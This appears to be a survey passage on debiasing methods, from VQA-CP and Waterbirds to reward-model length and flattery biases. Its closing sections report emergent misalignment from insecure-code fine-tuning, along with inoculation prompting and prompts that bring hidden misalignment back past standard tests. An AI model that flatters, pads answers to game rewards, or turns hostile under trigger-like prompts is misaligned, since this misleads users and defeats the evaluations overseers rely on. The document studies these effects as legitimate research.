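Most debiasing papers report gains on test sets whose bias the researchers knew in advance, and many researchers also chose their settings on those test sets. Clark and colleagues considered tuning their entropy penalty on data with a related but different shift. None of their datasets included such data, so they followed earlier work on VQA-CP and tuned the penalty on the test sets. From 2020, several groups checked how much of the reported improvement came from better use of core features.

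### Guessing the opposite on VQA-CP

Choosing settings on the test set is especially harmful on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the distribution of answers for each question type is roughly inverted between the training and test sets, and that most published methods exploit this, intentionally or not.

In the running example, the link between "not" and contradiction could reverse in later data. A predictor that treated "not" as evidence against contradiction would then score 80% on that data, more than the 75% from the content cue, but only 20% on the training distribution. Choosing settings on a reversed test set therefore favours models that overcorrect for the bias.

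Researchers usually checked for lost accuracy by retraining each method on VQA v2, the standard split. This check missed the problem because opposite answers such as "yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, so inverting the training frequencies changes little. Teney and colleagues instead set aside 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions and tested the same trained model on them, without retraining it.

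They also built three deliberately crude methods. The first ignores the image, identifies the question type from the opening words, and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. The second takes the ordinary UpDn model and discards its top answer. The third trains UpDn on extra copies of the questions with random images, and penalises it for giving the correct answer a high score on those copies. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

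| Method | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out VQA-CP training questions | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| Inverted guessing | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| UpDn, top answer forbidden | 40.6% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 30.9% | 31.8% |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 51.2% | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
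| Random images, λ = 12 | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. With λ set to 12, the random-image method also beat the best published overall score, which was 52.0%, achieved by the learned-mixin with its penalty. But the random-image method lost 10.5 points on held-out training questions, and retraining it on VQA v2 made this loss look smaller, at 2.7 points.

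Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. On these questions, the learned-mixin with its penalty scored 47.0%, three points above ordinary UpDn, and RUBi scored 43.2%, slightly below UpDn. The random-image method with λ at 5 gained 2.0 points on them in the test and lost 2.3 on the held-out ones. Teney and colleagues take this as a sign of some real improvement in generalisation, though the loss slightly exceeds the gain.

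### Visual cues without information

Some methods for VQA-CP try to make the model rely on the right part of the image. HINT uses records of where people looked to train the model so that its answer depends most on the regions people found most important. SCR penalises the model if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. Both measure dependence by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to each region's features.

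In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human importance scores with useless ones. One version subtracted each score from 1, so that the model learned to look at irrelevant regions. Two others used random scores, either fixed or redrawn every epoch.

| Cues | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test | HINT, training set | SCR, training set |
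|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Ordinary UpDn scored 40.1% on the test and 84.0% on the training set. The useless cues therefore produced the whole gain. Models trained on human cues and models trained on useless cues were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

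Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the methods work by disrupting training enough for the model to forget which answers were common. To test this, they added a loss term that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training questions, without any cues, gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 64.4% to 62.6%.

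The human cues had some effect on which image regions the models used. More of the correct answers depended mainly on a relevant region than with useless cues, but the share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that the image features in these experiments often lack the information a question asks about, so the model has nothing relevant to use. They report much larger benefits after correcting this. Their result is a reason to keep working on such methods, but it does not show that the original explanation of the VQA-CP gains was right.

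### What debiased models still encode

Better accuracy on HANS might mean that a model has learned better features, or only that its last layer uses the same features differently. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used linear probes to tell these apart. Each probe predicted one property of a sentence pair from BERT's representation of it: whether the hypothesis contains a negative word, whether all its words appear in the premise, or whether it is a subsequence of the premise. Half of the pairs had the property, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

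Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more examples to learn the property. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how many bits it takes to send the property labels to a receiver who already has the representations. The sender transmits a first block of labels at one bit each. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, where a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label predicted at 90% takes only 0.15 bits. Both sides then retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process for the next block. *Compression* is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with it, so a compression of 4 means an average of a quarter of a bit per label.

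The table gives compression for models trained on MNLI, each followed by accuracy on the matching HANS pairs without entailment.

| Training of BERT | Word overlap | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary | 3.2, 38.9% | 3.2, 6.5% |
| Product with word-overlap features | 4.0, 65.3% | 4.2, 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss with word-overlap features | 4.0, 67.4% | 4.4, 28.4% |
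| Confidence regularisation with a BERT trained on a small subset of the data | 4.6, 53.2% | 4.3, 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss with a small BERT, trained jointly | 4.9, 74.0% | 4.7, 57.6% |

Every debiasing method tested made the bias easier to extract, as measured by compression, than ordinary training did. Strengthening debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further. The effect seems specific to the bias, since compression for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, hardly changed on average.

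The link between compression and accuracy is less certain. Across seven combinations of dataset and bias, Mendelson and Belinkov found six positive correlations, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one of −0.26, for negative words in MNLI. Each correlation is based on six to eight models, too few for any of them to be significant at the usual 5% level. Among the SNLI models, two debiased ones did better on HANS than the ordinary model although their compression was lower.

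In the running example, a probe can extract information that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Suppose the encoder outputs both the content cue and the presence of "not". The last layer of an ordinary model uses both, while the last layer of a well-trained main model in a product gives "not" a weight of zero. A probe recovers "not" perfectly from either encoder. Mendelson and Belinkov add that a model may need information about negation to generalise well. Overcorrection could also make the bias extractable, because a main model must represent the bias to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes.

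The result is therefore evidence against the idea that these methods produce unbiased representations, but not against the gains in accuracy. It matters most if someone trains a new classifier on the same encoder, since that classifier could learn the bias again.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found the same increase on MNLI with reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation. They then trained the encoder to ignore the bias. Their loss pulls together the representations of examples that share a label but differ in their biased features, and pushes apart those of examples that a bias-only model treats as similar but that have different labels. This reduced compression for word overlap to 2.8, below the 3.3 of ordinary training. They also report higher out-of-distribution accuracy than earlier methods, so a model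 can become more robust without making the bias more extractable.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Many researchers use the Waterbirds dataset to compare debiasing methods with simpler alternatives. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background.

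| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in two of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it is lowest. They also split CelebA and MNLI into groups in this way. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. In MNLI, the spurious feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis.

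Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of the average loss of model θ on g.

In practice, each group has a weight that grows exponentially with its loss, and each training step minimises the weighted loss.

Group DRO, like the IRMv1 and REx penalties, has little effect once the network fits all its training data. With standard regularisation, it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early to prevent a perfect fit, the gains were larger and appeared on all three datasets. Penalising large weights, at up to 10,000 times the usual strength, also worked on the image datasets. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, first for ordinary training and then for group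 DRO.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | Not given |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse on the image datasets. A network that cannot fit all the training data fails first on the rare groups, since they contribute little to the average loss.

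Small groups also overfit more. Adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples makes training focus more on small groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Inexact group labels can still improve worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% under ordinary training.

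### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* whether group DRO was necessary. Their simplest alternative, group subsampling, discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Group reweighting keeps all the examples but samples each group equally often. They also tested class reweighting, which ignores the spurious feature, and Just Train Twice, which trains one model briefly and then trains a second on data where the examples the first misclassified are repeated many times.

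They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires validation labels for the spurious feature, even for methods that do not use such labels in training. The last two columns show averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and a dataset of toxic comments, with and without those validation labels.

| Method | Spurious feature labelled in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | Average, labelled validation set | Average, unlabelled validation set |
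|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

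Group DRO clearly outperformed subsampling only on MNLI. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because few MNLI examples contain the negation words. On the other datasets, subsampling did about as well and trained seven times faster.

The size of a reported gain depends just as much on the score for ordinary training. In Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison, which used a smaller search, ordinary training scored 63.7% on Waterbirds and group DRO scored 91.4%. With the larger search, this 28-point gap shrank to less than two points. Labels also helped more in the validation set than in the training set. Ordinary training with labelled validation data averaged 73.5%, while group DRO with labels only in the training set averaged 65.6%.

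Two results help explain why discarding data works as well as reweighting it. In a small artificial example, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting worked only if they stopped training at the right time, because the network eventually memorised the rare examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a maximum-margin classifier, balancing the groups by deleting data can reduce worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. Such a classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group contains more of them.

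Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels for the spurious feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) describes training a network in the ordinary way, freezing the encoder and fitting a new last layer on a small set with balanced groups. Only that small set needs the labels. Suppose the encoder in the running example outputs both cues, and the last layer is fitted to 100 pairs from each combination of label and "not". In that set "not" does not predict the label, so the fit does not favour using it. The method does not require removing the bias from the encoder, where the probes found it, but it cannot help if ordinary training never learned the core feature.

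How much work labelling takes depends on the bias. A word search finds every "not" in MNLI, but someone usually has to mark the background of each photograph. A bias-only ensemble does not need these labels in training, but it still needs some way of choosing its settings.

### Several biases at once

Waterbirds has one known bias with two values. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested seven methods on harder datasets, including Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD, using the same network and hyperparameter search for each method. In Biased MNIST, which they created, the model must recognise a digit in a three-by-three grid. Seven other features, such as the digit's colour, its position and the background texture, each take the value usually paired with that digit 70% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. GQA-OOD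 is a visual question answering dataset with many overlapping biases.

The table gives accuracy averaged over groups. The last two methods do not use labels for the bias. Learning from failure gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, and spectral decoupling penalises large outputs.

| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
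| Group reweighting | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Adversary | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRMv1 | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Learning from failure | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

On Biased MNIST, the methods that use feature labels received them for one of the seven features at a time. Group reweighting, group DRO and RUBi reduced reliance on that feature but not on the other six. Labelling more features did not help and usually lowered accuracy further. Seven features with ten values each have ten million combinations, so almost all the groups are empty.

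The number of groups also explains the poor averages on GQA-OOD, which combine results from four ways of defining the groups. With two groups, one for common answers and one for rare answers, IRMv1 scored 47.2% and group DRO 46.9%, both better than ordinary training. With 133,328 groups, IRMv1 scored 33.8% and group DRO 19.4%.

IRM was at a further disadvantage on CelebA and Biased MNIST because Shrestha and colleagues used the groups as its environments, and each group contains only one label. Only a predictor that makes no errors can be invariant across such environments, so these scores are weak evidence of how IRM would perform with suitable environments.

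They also chose settings using different versions of the validation set, from one that emphasised rare groups to one that exaggerated the training bias. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for group reweighting, group DRO and RUBi, three of the methods that had improved on ordinary training. It varied less for the adversary and IRMv1, but neither had improved on ordinary training.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on methods that need no bias labels, but their results only partly support this. Learning from Failure, one such method, did best on Biased MNIST but worse than ordinary training on CelebA. They also ran each method only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD.

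### Shifts between data sources

A more recent comparison, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), concerns text from several sources. If one hospital's notes mention drug abuse more often than another's, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital by its writing style and predict the label from that. It then fails when the rates change. The software simulates such changes and includes 19 training methods.

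In their training data, the two labels were equally common overall, as were the two sources, but the positive label made up 80% of one source and 20% of the other. These are the same rates as for "not" in the running example. In the main test, they swapped the two rates. They tried 16 random settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on three tasks: detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting death from hospital records and detecting hate speech.

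| Method | Drug abuse | Death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding examples from large groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Last-layer retraining | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Domain adversary | 85% | 36% | 52% | 57% |
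| Label-conditional adversary | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |

The two kinds of balancing had the highest averages. The label-conditional adversary did slightly worse than ordinary training, even though it aims for independence from the source given the label, which Tan and colleagues derive as the right condition for this problem. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached nine points on the death task. On that task, even balancing left accuracy for the worst group below the 50% expected by chance.

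A model's ordinary accuracy did not predict how well it handled the shift. For ordinarily trained models, worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates moved away from its training value. A designer with labelled sources can therefore measure accuracy on test data resampled at several ratios and use the results to estimate accuracy at others.

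These tests used two sources and one direction of shift. Balancing would be much harder with hundreds of sources.

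## Known biases in reward models and fine-tuned language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers designed the methods above for classifiers. From 2023, they applied the same ideas to *reward models*, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score that estimates how much people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly.

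People tend to choose longer responses and responses that agree with them, so length and agreement predict the preference label even when they don't improve the response. In test pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations rated by volunteers, raters preferred the longer response 66% of the time.

### Why optimisation amplifies a bias

A standard reward model r is a classifier for pairs. It gives the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ as

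σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. The policy π then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets the cost of moving.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 higher. As a classifier, the reward model predicts that people choose the longer one 52.5% of the time, which is a small bias. But with β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by e², or about 7.4.

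Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) saw this effect on a summarisation task in *Loose lips sink ships*. When they set β to zero instead of 0.05, the summaries became more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred them in only 42% of comparisons.

### A product of experts for length

To reduce length bias, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models jointly, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had done for classifiers. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The bias-only model had 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, and they added random noise to its input, which was meant to obscure the meaning of the text but not its length. They then trained the policy on the main model's scores alone.

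The paper's formula adds the logarithms of the two rewards, which is undefined when a reward is negative, as some of the reported ones are. If a and b are the differences in reward that the two models give a pair, a product of experts in the 2019 sense gives the preference probability

σ(a)σ(b) / [σ(a)σ(b) + σ(−a)σ(−b)] = σ(a + b),

so for preferences, a product of experts simply adds the rewards.

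The data were two collections of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. For the first, HH, the table shows the correlation between reward and response length for three starting models. The last two columns show how much longer the outputs became during reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, product | Added length, ordinary | Added length, product |
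|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 2% | 1% |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 7% | 4% |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 34% | 14% |

Alpaca had the weakest correlation but by far the largest growth in length, so the correlation alone poorly predicts the policy's behaviour. Human judges preferred the debiased Alpaca policy to the ordinary one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 preferred it 59.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues used few samples for the human comparison and say their method may not remove length bias completely.

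It is also unclear whether the small bias-only model learned to rely on length, since nothing in its training targeted length specifically. In tests with BLOOMZ models of four sizes, its accuracy in predicting human preferences was within one percentage point of the main model's. Either the bias-only model had learned much of the real task, or the main model had learned little beyond simple patterns.

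### Separate heads for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used response length directly. Their reward model has two linear output layers, or heads, on a shared representation. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimises

ranking loss on (r_Q + r_L) + λ_L [ |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) ] + λ_O |W_Q · W_L|,

where ρ is the correlation within a batch and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The first term adds the two scores, as a product of experts does. The second makes the length head follow length and the quality head ignore it, and the third keeps the heads' weights orthogonal. The policy trains on the quality score alone.

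The model started from Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot, and was trained on 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred response higher.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, without the orthogonality term | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
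| Two heads, with all terms | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Always choosing the longer response would score 66%, only four points below the ordinary model. With all terms, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

However, the table implies that the debiased model still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the human raters. The correlation term may not capture this preference because it pools responses to different prompts. Rewards can be uncorrelated with length across all prompts even when length influences the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

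GPT-4 also tends to favour long responses when it acts as a judge, so Chen and colleagues compared policies with similar average lengths. At averages of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated their policies above those trained on ordinary rewards, even when the ordinary policies also used length penalties and capped rewards. Eight college students compared responses to 60 prompts at each of three lengths and also preferred the new policies. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same or rose slightly. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and covers one bias, although that bias came from real human ratings.

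### Penalties for counterfactual invariance

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, adapted Veitch and colleagues' penalties for counterfactual invariance to reward models. They sort responses into bins by length, or by another known bias, and minimise

ranking loss + λ Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

where the sum covers all pairs of bins and MMD is the distance between distributions that Veitch and colleagues used. The unconditional version compares all responses, while the conditional version compares preferred and rejected responses separately.

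To test flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%, the same rates as for "not" in the running example. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

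The paper derives the unconditional version from its causal diagram, but the conditional version worked better in this experiment. This agrees with Veitch and colleagues' rule, because the preference label determined where the phrase went. The experiment tests flattery only narrowly, because the user in each prompt had suggested the correct answer. The phrase was therefore true, and the policy only had to drop a stock expression.

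To study length bias, Wang and colleagues used ordinary preference data without an added bias. Policies trained with either penalty won more comparisons against the starting model than policies trained on ordinary rewards with a length penalty. Larger values of λ led the reward model to rank shorter responses higher. This shows a weaker bias towards long responses, but a large enough λ could also bias the model against them.

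A third experiment used reviews filtered so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives the resulting accuracy at classifying sentiment, averaged over three concepts per dataset and over reviews with and without the concept.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| IMDB | 74% | 88% | 59% |
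| Amazon shoes | 63% | 62% | 83% |

Both penalties reduced the measured bias for all nine concepts, but each failed to improve accuracy on one dataset. The conditional penalty lowered accuracy by 15 points on IMDB, and choosing between the two by measured bias alone would have meant picking the worse one on that dataset.

### Recovering the core features

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, first try to recover the core features, then train the reward model only on those. They assume that a text is an invertible function of hidden core variables Z_C and hidden spurious variables Z_S, and that the designer can observe a proxy S for the bias, such as length. Their first theorem requires that Z_C be independent of S, and that each event that depends on Z_S have different probabilities under at least two values of S. The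 data then determine Z_C up to an invertible transformation, so no core information is lost.

The independence requirement is strict. In the running example, the content cue and "not" agree in 65% of pairs, so the content cue would also count as spurious under the theorem. Similarly, if good answers do tend to be longer, the theorem excludes whatever makes them both good and long.

The second theorem requires several human raters instead of a stand-in for the bias. Each rater scores responses by a linear function of some of the hidden variables. If every rater uses all the core variables and no spurious variable influences every rater, the variables they all use are the core ones. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious variable that influences every rater would look like a core one. Length could easily influence every rater.

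In practice, they use the first setting and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each text and then reconstructs it. Its loss is

reconstruction error + β · KL + λ · HSIC(Z_C, S),

where the KL term keeps the hidden variables close to a learned distribution that depends on S, and HSIC measures statistical dependence. A small network then learns rewards from Z_C.

The experiment used an autoencoder built from BERT and GPT-2, both far smaller than current chatbots, and biases that the researchers injected themselves. The table shows each reward model's lowest accuracy across different strengths of the bias in the test data.

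| Reward model | Flattery | Concepts in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Recovered core features | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The gains are large, but 63% is still low for a choice between two responses. Ng and colleagues measured the reward models rather than policies trained with them, and their experiments did not cover length bias.

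### Blocking new reliance during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on examples, without a reward model, can also introduce a bias. In one case, called emergent misalignment, language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a spurious correlation. The examples teach both the coding task and the character of a malicious programmer, and the character carries over to other topics.

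Their method, GRASP, avoids erasing the spurious factor, because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. Instead, it prevents fine-tuning from adding to the model's reliance on it:

1. Fine-tune in the ordinary way with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update ΔW for each weight matrix.
2. For each matrix, find the output direction u and input direction v that account for the largest single part of ΔW.
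3. Discard the update and fine-tune again, replacing each gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

The third step removes the part of each gradient that would strengthen the link between v and u. It does not change the pretrained weights along those directions, whereas LEACE and similar methods delete a direction from the representation.

The method assumes that the spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task spreads over many directions. Let s be the size of the spurious push, m the size of the average task gradient and k the number of task directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the alignment between the directions found and the true ones, where 1 is perfect, is at least

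1 − 2m / (s√k),

minus an error that shrinks with more data. If m is a quarter of s and k is 25, the bound is 0.9. If m equals s and k is 4, it is zero and guarantees nothing.

The experiments covered three tasks. In the first two, "task performance" means reproducing the bad behaviour in its own domain, because the aim was to keep it from spreading to other domains. GPT-4o scored the medical and financial answers from 0 to 5.

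| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32B model | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Not given | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Task performance | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5B model | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Not given | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Task performance | Not given | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5B model | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 33.6% | 47.3% | 39.7% |
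| | Substance of financial advice | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

On insecure code, GRASP beat an earlier method that deletes labelled directions from the network's activations during fine-tuning. The earlier method left 0.5% of answers misaligned and reduced task performance to 84.8%. The medical result is less certain because it rests on a drop from roughly 20 misaligned answers to four. The financial data came from real Reddit posts, though the researchers chose a sample that was 70% right-leaning. GRASP more than halved the political drift, but the model still gave worse financial advice than before fine-tuning, so the best choice by both measures was not to fine-tune on those posts.

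GRASP also depends on the spurious factor being the largest part of the update. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) found evidence of the opposite in classification tasks. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters without LoRA, then kept only the largest 5% to 20% of the components of each update. This narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and the rest by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The datasets included MNLI, with word overlap as the shortcut.

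Both results could be right, because every insecure-code example reflects a malicious character, whereas word overlap is a weaker cue that many MNLI pairs lack. Sun and Troitskii also found that LoRA updates did not have the structure their method needs. But applying GRASP to a dataset like MNLI might stop the model from learning the task while still letting it learn the shortcut, so it is important to check what the largest component does before removing it.

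### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025, two groups published a simpler approach that both called *inoculation prompting*. During training, the prompts include an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, while the responses stay unchanged. The instruction is removed at test time.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code, and the model still learned the narrow task.

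*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a known dataset bias by training Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. Describing the correlation in the training prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, but describing a false one, about food or shoe size, helped much less. No training review contradicted the correlation, so the groups could not have been balanced.

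Wichers and colleagues also reduced flattery in the small model Gemma 2B, which they trained on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. They suggest testing instructions before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the trait. Across the instructions they tried, how strongly an instruction produced the trait before training correlated with its success at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews but only 0.57 for flattery.

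Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. To test this, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, showed a weaker effect.

On this account, inoculation can be interpreted as resembling a bias-only model, though neither group claims this. If the inoculation instruction raises a model's probability for a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the gradient on that word falls from 0.99 to 0.05. A confident bias-only model reduces the main model's gradient in a similar way in a product of experts.

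The main difference is that a designer can discard a bias-only model after training, along with whatever it learned, whereas inoculation uses one set of weights for both roles. Removing the instruction therefore does not remove anything the model learned to do while the instruction was present. Inoculation also has no equivalent of the product-of-experts derivation, which shows what the main model should learn if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate.

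### Prompts that bring the trait back

In the first experiments, Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated review model to use ambiance, and it relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation did. Inoculation also increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour in two of the six models they tested.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction brought back broad misalignment, even when the prompts had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own responses, or on responses that included reasoning, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The finding matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, although Dubiński and colleagues describe their own experiments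 as small-scale and artificial.

Mixing in harmless data also reduced misalignment on ordinary questions without removing it elsewhere. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A standard test set can therefore miss a bias that appears only in contexts resembling the training data, just as ordinary NLI test sets missed the reliance on word overlap that HANS exposed.

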